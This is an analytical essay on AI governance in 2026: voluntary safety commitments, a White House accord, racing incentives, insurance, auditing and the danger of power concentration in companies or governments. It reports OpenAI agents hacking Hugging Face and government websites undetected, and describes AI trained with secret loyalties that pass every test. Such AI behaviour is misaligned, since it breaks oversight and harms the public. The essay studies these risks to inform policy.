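Cibralic and colleagues doubt that governments can manage alone, and most of their RAND study is about who could help them. They used interviews and tabletop exercises, in which participants act out their decisions in an imaginary crisis. These methods can show which measures experienced people think practical, but not whether the measures prevent accidents. In an earlier RAND study, Romanosky and colleagues questioned 24 American experts and also favoured measures that need no federal involvement.

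Cibralic and colleagues describe three roles. Companies that build or use AI would manage its risks themselves. Large buyers, investors and insurers would reward careful developers. Employers, unions and charities would help people through the changes.

A frontier developer could manage risk by writing a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This would mainly take staff time and delay sales. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain made offshore operators submit safety cases to a regulator, which can reject them. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI wanted to make "very confident safety cases", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), but OpenAI itself decides whether they are good enough. RAND expects small firms that only use AI to do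 less, such as keep a list of what they use it for and give staff a way to override it.

A large bank could reward safety by refusing to buy any model that outsiders had not tested. The developer would pay for the tests, and the bank would have fewer models to choose from. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies have used this kind of pressure since 2004, when they agreed a security standard for shops that accept their cards. Shops pay to comply because they can hardly do without cards. A bank has much less power over the few companies that make frontier models.

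Investors could also ask for more caution, but they have other priorities. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that about 80 of the 261 pages in Anthropic's stock market prospectus described risks, including existential ones. The listing in November was still the largest ever. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, however much damage the company does to others.

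Unions can negotiate compensation for workers who lose their jobs to machines. In 2023 the Culinary Union in Las Vegas won a promise from large casino companies to pay members $2,000 for each year worked if technology eliminated their jobs. Because the employers must pay, they have a reason to retrain workers instead. But only about a tenth of American employees belong to a union.

### The promise that Anthropic dropped

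Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the clearest example of a company promising to manage its own risks. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and removed this promise. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told *TIME* that promises by one company made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The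 head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns.

Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of its safety plans and a risk report every three to six months, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for outside reviewers and has an appendix on how the company will respond to competitors. Anthropic now promises to pause only if it has a significant lead.

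Anthropic's new policy gives outsiders more information but fewer commitments to hold the company to. Under the old policy, a journalist could ask whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were ready. Now most of the answer depends on Anthropic's judgement of its own risks and its rivals' progress. The reports may also go out of date quickly. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, it almost triples in six months.

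Anthropic's old promise was less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay from inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. Anthropic revised the new version four more times between April and July.

### The White House accord

Seven people signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: President Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, now part of SpaceX. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

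The companies made four commitments, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. According to CNA, they agreed dates for carrying them out on 3 December, and iDNES.cz (2026) reported the main ones the next day.

| Commitment | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep them from hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
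| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets faults fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports | "Will aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

These dates are for hiring people and holding a meeting. The companies announced no date for finishing an audit and did not promise to publish the results. As Görgen points out, no public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks its word. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The House speaker, Mike Johnson, spoke of consequences for companies that break it but did not specify them. The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat a false claim to follow the accord as deception.

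The companies were already doing some of these things, so the accord may change little at the most careful ones. It could matter more at a company with weaker procedures, although an independent committee has limited power where one person controls the board. Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of Meta's votes and can replace directors who oppose him.

Internal checks also depend on managers acting on warnings. Görgen cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees warned management months before the Hugging Face attack that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. Managers reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. A team with the power to delay a release might have prevented the attack, but the accord does not require companies to give their teams this power.

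### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, employees of AI companies called for a slower pace of AI development in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and countries would cooperate.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Musk also supported Amodei's suggestion. But Huang and Zuckerberg played down the danger of runaway AI, the Associated Press reported in Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

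Outside evaluators can tell the public more about a company, but they do not slow it down. By early December there had been individual pauses, such as OpenAI's, but no agreement on pace, and the leading companies were still releasing new top models.

Employees could probably force a slowdown if enough of them refused to work, because few people can do their jobs. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. But employees who own shares in a fast-growing company lose money if it slows down.

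### Why one company cannot easily slow down alone

Suppose two companies share a market worth 100 points a year. If they develop AI at the same speed, each earns 50. If one races and the other slows down, the racer earns 80 and the slower company 20. Racing also makes a serious accident more likely, and an accident would turn customers and governments against both companies. Suppose, then, that each company that races lowers the expected earnings of both companies by 20 points each.

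| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows down** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| **Company A races** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If B slows down, A earns 60 by racing and 50 by slowing down. If B races, A earns 10 by racing and nothing by slowing down. Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true for B. In this situation, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, both race and earn 10 each, although each would earn 50 if both slowed down.

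In this example, a charge of more than 10 points on any company that raced would make slowing down the better choice in every case. The EU's maximum fine, 3 per cent of turnover, would cost a racer with sales of 80 only 2.4 points. Making companies pay for more of the damage they do to others could raise the cost much further.

The companies might also cooperate because they face the same choice every year. If A raced while B held back, A would gain 10 points once. B would probably start racing too, and A would then lose 40 points every year. Fear of that loss could sustain an agreement if each company could see what the other was doing. Evaluators inside both companies would help them do so, which would make Amodei's second step more practical once his first was in place.

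Cooperation breaks down if one side expects the race to end soon. A company that thought its next model could automate AI research and put it permanently ahead would have little to fear from retaliation. An agreement is also harder to keep when more companies are involved. Meta's chief executive doubts that a slowdown is necessary, and Chinese developers have not promised one. American companies that agreed on a pace of development might face antitrust suits.

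The numbers are based on the assumption that slowing down costs a company a great deal, which is true of a long pause but not of a short one. OpenAI could stop part of its training for two weeks without losing its customers. A careful company may also attract buyers that value reliability, such as hospitals. Anthropic has an interest in believing that it must keep up, because this belief lets it grow and call growth the safer choice.

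Some people who worry about AI also doubt that a slowdown would do more good than harm. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours rules that do not put careful companies at a disadvantage and that limit only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.

### What an insurer would need to know

Even without a regulator, insurers could give companies a reason to be careful by charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them. After criminals began extorting large sums from companies by locking their computers, many insurers would cover only companies whose staff logged in with a second proof of identity besides a password. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article published by the OECD's AI observatory, recommends the same approach to AI.

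Most insurers are doing the opposite. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American policies, offers clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI, such as injury and property damage. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them. Regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of requests to exclude AI damage by April 2026, according to a report by The Information cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

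CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI use in the United States and says it is "regulating by withdrawal". This seems exaggerated. Large firms have kept expanding their use of AI agents, so many are apparently willing to carry the risk themselves.

To set a price, an insurer needs records of past losses, agreed definitions of an AI failure, and an estimate of how many customers could fail at once. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Underwriting Brake* (2026) argues that underwriters have none of these. Most known losses are also small. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had given him wrong information about a discount.

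AI failures are hard to insure when many companies use the same model, because they can all lose money at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $10 million to an AI failure. It expects ten claims a year, or $100 million, so it has to charge each company about $100,000 plus a share of its own costs. If the failures are independent, claims will pass $200 million less than once in 500 years. But if all 1,000 companies use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays $10 billion in about one year out of a hundred and nothing in the others. The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs about 50 times as much money in reserve.

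Many businesses build on models from a few companies, so it is quite possible for their AI systems to fail at the same time. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports an estimate by AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage. AIUC benefits if businesses worry about this, and nobody can check the figure against experience. Insurers paid out more than that for natural disasters in 2024, but those payments covered many separate events around the world.

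A few specialists do sell AI liability cover. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* describes three, including Armilla, which requires continuing checks of a customer's models. This is close to what RAND has in mind, but the cover is for businesses that use AI, so it puts only indirect pressure on the companies that train frontier models.

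Insurers have needed the state's help to cover the largest risks. In the 1950s they would not cover the full cost of a nuclear accident, so in 1957 Congress limited the liability of reactor operators and promised public money above what private insurers would pay. Insurance also depends on liability law. If courts do not hold a developer responsible for what its AI agents do, the developer has little reason to buy insurance.

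### Who audits the auditors?

Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor, and presumably pays it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not agree on a common, government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. One company's auditor might therefore spend months on its records while another company's auditor reads only a summary, and both companies could claim to have passed.

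An auditor who depends on a client for income has a reason to please it. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid huge debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies and punish bad work, but no such board supervises AI auditors.

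*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

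AI companies could copy this without a law by paying into a common fund and letting somebody else assign the auditors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been discussing a joint body since July, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Görgen. They hope to launch it by early 2027, and it would decide, among other things, how companies should report incidents. The body could run such a fund, but the companies under audit would also run the body. In Gujarat, honest auditing had much of its effect because a state regulator received the reports and could punish polluters.

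Independent researchers sometimes find what a company has missed. OpenAI did not notice that its agents had got into the websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, but researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions. Civil society can also go to court, and one legal advocacy group has sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law over the Hugging Face attack. Unlike METR in July, neither Transluce nor the legal group needed OpenAI to choose it. However, outsiders can usually examine only what an agent does outside the company's own computers.

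### Can a promise become a law?

The main objection to all these measures is that companies are most tempted to drop voluntary rules when a rival pulls ahead, which is also when they are most likely to take risks. Anthropic's change of policy is good evidence for this, because the company gave competition as its reason.

*Beyond Regulation*, an essay from the Institute for Sustainable Development, compares RAND's advice to giving car buyers instructions for making their own seat belts. It proposes making developers liable for faults in their models and having chip and cloud companies refuse computing power to any developer that ignores safety standards. The comparison is slightly unfair, since RAND's advice places the heaviest demands on frontier developers and large cloud companies and asks little of small firms. Refusing computing power would be a strong sanction, but cloud companies would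 have to turn away some of their best customers, and Google would be judging its competitors.

Defenders of voluntary rules reply that such rules can become law later. The signatories of the accord accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". GovAI reports that company safety frameworks like Anthropic's have already served as a basis for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines if they don't.

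However, California's SB 53 requires a company to have a framework but lets the company write it. The company can also change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This allows companies to drop even their strictest commitments. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect.

Electrical safety is a more encouraging example. In the 1890s American insurers were paying for many fires caused by bad wiring, so they helped fund a testing laboratory, now called UL, and write a national wiring code, published in 1897. States and cities later made the code law, and inspectors still enforce versions of it. Insurers could help write the code because they knew what had caused the fires they paid for. AI companies hold most of the comparable records of AI failures, and the accord does not require them to share these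 with insurers or other outsiders.

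## Which is the greater danger, a company that outgrows the state or a state that commands the AI?

The state is probably the greater danger, at least while AI progress stays near its present speed. A company could overpower its own government only if AI began to improve several times faster than it does now. Heads of government don't need this speedup, because they already command soldiers and police, and AI could free them from having to keep those people on their side. The worst case may be a partnership between a company and a head of government, because a president who shares in a company's power has little reason to restrain it. In all these cases the AI obeys its owners, unlike in the takeover that Paul Christiano fears.

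### How a short lead could become a large one

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, compares defence against AI to policing, where the police need cars once criminals have them. Programmers already need AI to find software flaws before attackers do. Auditors may eventually need it against automated fraud, and armies against intelligent drones. Safety would then depend on having AI about as good as the attacker's, and Cotra asks what would happen if one company's AI were far better than everyone else's.

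Today the leading companies are within a few months of each other, and their chatbots are fairly interchangeable. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months will mean much more progress. The leading company could then have a system that nobody could defend against without its help, so the army and the police would have to rely on that company. If it had trained its AI to obey the chief executive, Cotra writes, the government would in effect be in the hands of foreign double agents. The company could also keep the system to itself and use it to develop weapons.

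Cotra gives no figures, but the effect is easy to calculate. If the ability of the best models doubles every d months, a three-month lead is worth a factor of

2^(3/d)

The table applies this to the time horizon, and assumes that the rival's model can do tasks that take a skilled person 10 hours.

| Doubling time | What a three-month lead is worth | Length of task the leader's model can do |
|---|---|---|
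| Four months, the estimate for 2026 | 1.7 times | 17 hours |
| One month | 8 times | 80 hours, or two working weeks |
| Half a month | 64 times | 640 hours, or about four working months |

People in the industry expect a lead of about this length. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI's development, asked some 100 people at a talk, about 40 per cent of whom worked for frontier companies, how far ahead a company would be when it had fully automated its own research. The typical answer was three months, and they expected the company to give up only a third of that lead to make its work safer, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). With a one-month doubling time, that would cut the leader's advantage from eight times to four. A show of hands is weak evidence, but some of these people may take part in deciding how much of a lead to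 give up.

### The premise nobody has tested

The argument depends on AI research speeding up greatly once AI does most of it, which nobody has seen happen yet. The best measurement is METR's, which found AI development at Anthropic running about twice as fast as before. If the four-month trend includes none of that gain, the doubling time falls to two months and a three-month lead amounts to a factor of 2.8. At the top of METR's range, a threefold speedup, the factor is 4.8. The trend probably includes some of the gain, so both figures are likely too high. A factor of 64 would require progress eight times as fast as the trend.

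Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within the next year or two. If he is right, measurements from 2026 are a poor guide to later progress, because a self-reinforcing process looks slow at the beginning. The gap between the leading companies, which has stayed small so far, would give an early sign. If one company's lead kept growing for a year even though its rivals spent as much on computing power, Cotra's argument would look much stronger.

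She also assumes that a large lead in ability would turn into physical power. A system that designs a superb drone still needs a factory to build it, and the factory needs workers, metal and electricity in a country with its own police. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no company earns even 1 per cent of the world's income, while the largest country earns about a quarter. Anthropic's sales in spring 2026 came to about 0.03 per cent of world output. A company could grow quickly from there, but only if its government failed to notice or decided not to act.

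### A company that did have an army

The British East India Company, founded in 1600, became a ruler, and the British state later brought it under control. Mukunda compares AI companies with it in *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a Bulgarian version of his column for Bloomberg. The company minted coins, collected taxes, ran courts and had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. After winning the right to tax Bengal in 1765, it raised taxes during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people and perhaps as many as ten million.

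By the eighteenth century Parliament had power over the Company, because the Company's monopoly expired unless Parliament renewed it. In 1772 the Company also needed a government loan to avoid bankruptcy, and Parliament attached conditions.

| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Made the directors send ministers their letters on India's government, army and revenue, and named a governor-general and council for Bengal |
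| 1784 | Set up a board of up to six senior politicians to supervise the Company's rule, but left it its trade and the right to appoint its staff |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly of trade with India, except in tea |
| 1833 | Ended its remaining trade, so that it only administered India on Britain's behalf |
| 1858 | Transferred its territory and army to the Crown |

The comparison holds best for information and money. Parliament began by making the Company show its letters, but no American authority can demand as much from a frontier company about its internal models. Reform was slow partly because the Company had friends in Parliament. According to Mukunda, nearly a quarter of the House of Commons owned its shares or took its money in the 1770s. He compares this with the $29 million that AI billionaires spent on a single Democratic primary in New York in 2026. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic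 and Google DeepMind also sat at the table with national leaders at that year's G7 summit.

Distance is one point where the comparison with the East India Company fails. A letter from London took about half a year to reach Calcutta, so the Company's men could start a war before anyone at home heard of it. The American order to Anthropic in June 2026 took effect the same evening. Chesterman adds that today's technology companies lack the Company's economic and military power, though he thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. They also have no charter that expires every 20 years, so legislators never have to decide whether to let them continue.

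The most worrying difference is speed. Parliament took 85 years to bring the East India Company under control and had time for several half-measures, whereas Cotra's company might pull ahead within months. The East India Company's army also consisted of people. Software trained to obey would not have mutinied, as many of the Company's Indian soldiers did in 1857, and the rebellion that followed ended the Company's rule.

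The people of India did not become much safer when the British state took over from the East India Company. They had no vote in the Parliament that now ruled them, and more than five million died in the famine of 1876 to 1878.

### Soldiers who cannot refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. Because these people can refuse to cooperate, they hold some power even where there are no elections. The study describes three ways AI could remove this check.

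A leader could replace staff with AI that is loyal only to him. Armies would probably be cautious at first, but competition with other armies could rush them. A developer could give an AI a secret loyalty, so that it passed every test and appeared to serve the public while working for one person. If AI systems design their successors, that loyalty could pass from one generation to the next without any other human knowing. A few officials or executives could also keep the best systems for planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design to themselves, and build up power until nobody could resist them.

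Dean Ball, the policy writer who doubts that laws can control an industrial revolution, shares much of this worry. He joined OpenAI in 2026 and wrote Hyperdimensional's *These Parchment Barriers* as a personal view for a company blog. The title comes from James Madison, who doubted that written limits would restrain anyone hungry for power. Ball cites David Hume's remark that rulers have only public opinion to support them, and thinks machines may soon make it false. People could then keep voting but lose their influence, much as Kulveit and colleagues expect to happen gradually.

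Rulers need people to obey them, as the failed 1991 coup in Moscow showed, but it is much less certain that AI could replace those people. No army is close to fighting without soldiers, and Davidson and his co-authors are writing about future systems that surpass the best human experts. Even so, a ruler would gain a lot from needing fewer people. A secret police force has to hire thousands of informers and analysts, some of whom leak information or change sides. If AI did most of the listening and reading, a few dozen loyal officers might be enough.

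The proposed safeguards apply to both companies and governments. AI companies would write and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, have auditors look for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several other parties. Governments would set principles for their own use of AI, supervise frontier companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

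The Pentagon already buys AI from several companies, after having trouble replacing Claude. This protects it from a supplier with a secret loyalty, since a compromised system would have to get past the others. It protects less against a president, who could cancel the contract of any supplier whose AI refused his orders. Audits for secret loyalties would help against both dangers, but an auditor would need to see how the developer trained the model, and METR could not examine this after the Hugging Face attack.

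### A 23 per cent chance?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. Routes led by a company's boss alone account for about 8 of those percentage points, and most of the other 15 involve a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy teaming up with a leading AI company.

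The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who gave each assumption an even chance of being true would put the overall risk at just under 6 per cent.

The figures are also mostly judgement. The author combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and says the ranges are wide. Small errors multiply in this kind of calculation. If a route needs five things to happen and the author overestimates each probability by a quarter, the result is about three times too high.

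The ranking deserves more trust than the numbers because anyone can check the reasoning behind it. As nonplus argues, a company's own government would probably notice its growing power and could step in. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives the same reason for thinking that a private company is the least likely kind of organisation to end up ruling the world. An autocrat or president has no stronger authority at home that could step in.

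The June 2026 order worked within hours, which supports the claim that a government can stop a company. That year's events give much less evidence that a government can see what a company is doing. Australia learned of the Medicare break-in from OpenAI's email, and no American authority has a right to inspect models that companies use only internally, which are the models Cotra's company would keep to itself. If governments stay this badly informed, 8 points for company-led routes is probably too low. A right to inspect would reduce that risk more than most other measures.

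### Strong enough to act, checked enough to be safe

Daron Acemoglu, who produced the best-known low estimate of AI's economic gains, wrote *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) with the political scientist James Robinson. They call the state Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's book. A Despotic Leviathan is a strong state that nobody can restrain. An Absent Leviathan is too weak to keep order, so people live in fear of each other. They argue that liberty depends on a Shackled Leviathan, a capable state that citizens, courts and associations are strong enough to restrain. The state and those who restrain it must both keep growing stronger, or the country leaves the corridor between despotism and disorder.

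*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) traces countries on these two scales over time. Britain stays inside the corridor throughout. China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979, both towards an overly powerful state, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo remains weak on both scales. The results mostly match the book, but this is weak evidence because the language models may have learned the book's argument in training.

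*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that very capable AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. It could give the state so much power to watch and control people that the state became despotic, or it could spread so quickly to private groups that the state lost its legitimacy and could no longer govern. A company that outgrew its government would be an extreme case of the second outcome. In ARI's *Future Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock compares keeping this balance to walking a high wire, with each large advance in technology sending a gust of wind across it.

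Bullock and colleagues look for these effects at three levels: the decisions of individual officials, the structure of public organisations, and democratic politics. For example, AI might replace the clerk who can see that a rule is producing a cruel result, the manager who would have passed on the complaint, and the open debate in which voters would have heard about it. They recommend technical safeguards, institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight, and rules that officials can adapt. These recommendations are sensible but very general, and most governments would claim to be following them already.

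Their idea is more useful as a test. For any arrangement, one can ask who could stop a company and who could stop the government.

### Four arrangements

| Who is in charge | Who could stop a company | Who could stop the government | A precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated private companies | Regulators, if they can see inside | Courts, voters and companies that refuse | American nuclear power stations since 1954 |
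| The state, after nationalisation | The government, as its owner | Courts and voters | American nuclear weapons since 1946 |
| Several democracies jointly | The member governments | The other members | The Intelsat satellite network from 1964 |
| Many holders, through deliberate dispersal | Rivals with similar AI | Anyone with similar AI | Nuclear weapons after the first Soviet test in 1949 |

**Regulated private companies.** Private ownership leaves several organisations able to refuse government demands. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon in February 2026, and courts then heard the dispute in public. But company law gives weak protection against a company's own boss. Elon Musk kept about 85 per cent of the votes when SpaceX, which now includes xAI, sold shares to the public in June, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk is building a form of capitalism that Adam Smith would hate*. Only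 holders of a class of shares that he controls can vote to remove him.

Cotra suggests two rules, and an outside body would check that companies follow them. A company would have to sell any model it uses internally, so it could not keep a decisive advantage. It would also have to train its models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly changing this.

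The rule on sales conflicts with the case for withholding dangerous models. It would have forced Anthropic to sell Claude Mythos Preview in April, when almost all the software flaws the model had found had not yet been fixed. A more workable version might require a company to give early access to several governments and independent security teams, so that it would not be the only one with the model but would not have to put it on general sale.

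The strongest reason for nationalisation is legitimacy. Forethought argues that nobody designed company boards to hold political power, and that democratic government is the best way of holding it that anyone has tried. It also expects a government to step in anyway once a company comes close to such power, and a hurried takeover would probably go badly. State ownership would also end the race between American companies, though not the race with China.

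*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a forum post, argues that existing American law is enough for the government to take control of such a technology on national security grounds. That seems too confident about outright seizure, since the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking the steel mills. But the post also predicts that softer forms of government control will be fairly easy and will grow over time, and the June order fits this. The government obtained promises from Anthropic about future models within 19 days, without owning any part of the company.

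The case against nationalisation is that it removes most of the people who could refuse a government's orders. A president can dismiss the head of a state laboratory, who has no shareholders or other customers to turn to for support. Nuclear weapons are an uncomfortable precedent. In 1946 Congress put the American programme under a civilian commission so that the army would not control it, but the decision to use the weapons still came to rest with the president, who can order a nuclear attack today without anyone else's consent.

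State ownership would not necessarily prevent accidents either. The Soviet state designed, owned and inspected the Chernobyl reactor. Soviet engineers had seen in 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power of that type of reactor, but they had not corrected the fault when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. An official who runs a project and judges its safety has the same reason as a company to overlook problems, and can also make the evidence secret.

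**Joint control by several democracies.** Dario Amodei of Anthropic told CBS in September that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company. He favoured "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments, according to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. Forethought has outlined a possible version, in which a coalition of democracies would run the first project to build AGI. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. The terms would be temporary, because people could design something better later with AI's help. Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, began under temporary terms in 1964 and got permanent ones nine years later.

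Forethought would give each member a fixed share of the votes, weighted by size. With one vote per country, each of about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country could gain control by multiplying its population, perhaps by adding digital citizens. Fixed shares would avoid both problems but could become very unfair as populations change.

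Leaving out most of the world is harder to defend. Forethought replies that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people matters far more than expanding that coalition to all eight billion. It also cites a 24-country survey in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, against 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. But an opinion poll is a poor reason to deny a country a say in its future, and 31 per cent is still a sizeable minority. Forethought would offer outsiders a large share of the benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, partly to discourage them from stealing the technology or attacking the project.

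The proposal is unfinished, and its author does not claim that it is the best option overall. Its main weakness is that the other members would depend on the United States to keep its word, since most of the world's AI computing power is there. They would have some leverage if the Netherlands and Taiwan were members, because frontier chips depend on companies in both. Time is the other obstacle. Amodei called joint governance "the work of years", and Obsolete points out that he also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year.

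**Deliberate dispersal.** Basu observes in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them. Restraint took hold after the Soviet Union and a few others had built their own, and he thinks the same logic may apply to AI. This is a single case from the end of a world war. It also supports dispersal among a handful of governments rather than among everyone, since the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in 1968 to stop the weapons from spreading further.

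Deterrence works only if the victim knows who attacked. A missile has a visible launch site, but OpenAI did not discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. Another problem, according to Cotra, is that keeping several companies level tightens the race between them, which leaves each less time to make its systems safe.

Ball concludes that AI needs a balance of power rather than maximal decentralisation. He would not accept a world where any malicious individual could easily harm thousands of people, or where one or a few companies controlled the economy. Although this position suits his employer, which is large but has rivals, it is close to the test that Acemoglu and Robinson would apply.

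On that test, private companies under much stricter supervision look like the best arrangement for now. Governments can add independent inspection, several suppliers and audits for secret loyalties to the present system, which would protect against both an ambitious company boss and an ambitious president. The inspectors would have to answer to the legislature or the courts as well as the president, or he would gain a private view of every company's most powerful models. Nationalisation protects against the boss but makes the president stronger, and it would be hard to reverse. If AI research speeds up sharply, governments would probably take control anyway, so democracies have good reason to draft the terms of joint control before then.

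### Whether to build it at all

All four arrangements assume that somebody will build such systems. A paper from Harvard's Ash Center (2024) calls for "a democratic greenlight, not just guardrails". It argues that building AGI is a choice and that a few people at very few companies are making it for everyone, which is undemocratic for a technology that could change so much. A company's board cannot represent all of society, even if its members mean well.

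Obsolete makes the same objection to Amodei, who says that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. It argues that a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build the technology. Anthropic once asked around 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles it trains Claude on. But the company decided what to do with their answers, and nobody asked whether Claude should exist. Obsolete suggests a citizens' assembly or a referendum on whether to let AI improve itself.

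Societies have rarely voted on new technologies in advance. Nobody held a referendum on electricity or the internet, and early voters would have known too little to judge them, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. Supporters of a vote on AI can answer that several heads of AI companies have described their own product as a threat to human survival, which no inventor or investor said of electricity. A referendum would also be hard to word. A ban on "AGI" would need a definition that courts could apply, and a ban on AI improving itself would have to distinguish that from the help AI already gives programmers.

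A vote can stop a technology even at a late stage. In November 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent against opening the completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it has never run. But the countries around Austria went on building reactors, and in 1986 fallout from Chernobyl still fell on Austria. An Austrian vote against building superintelligence would have similar limits. An American vote would matter far more, because most of the frontier companies and most of their computing power are in the United States.
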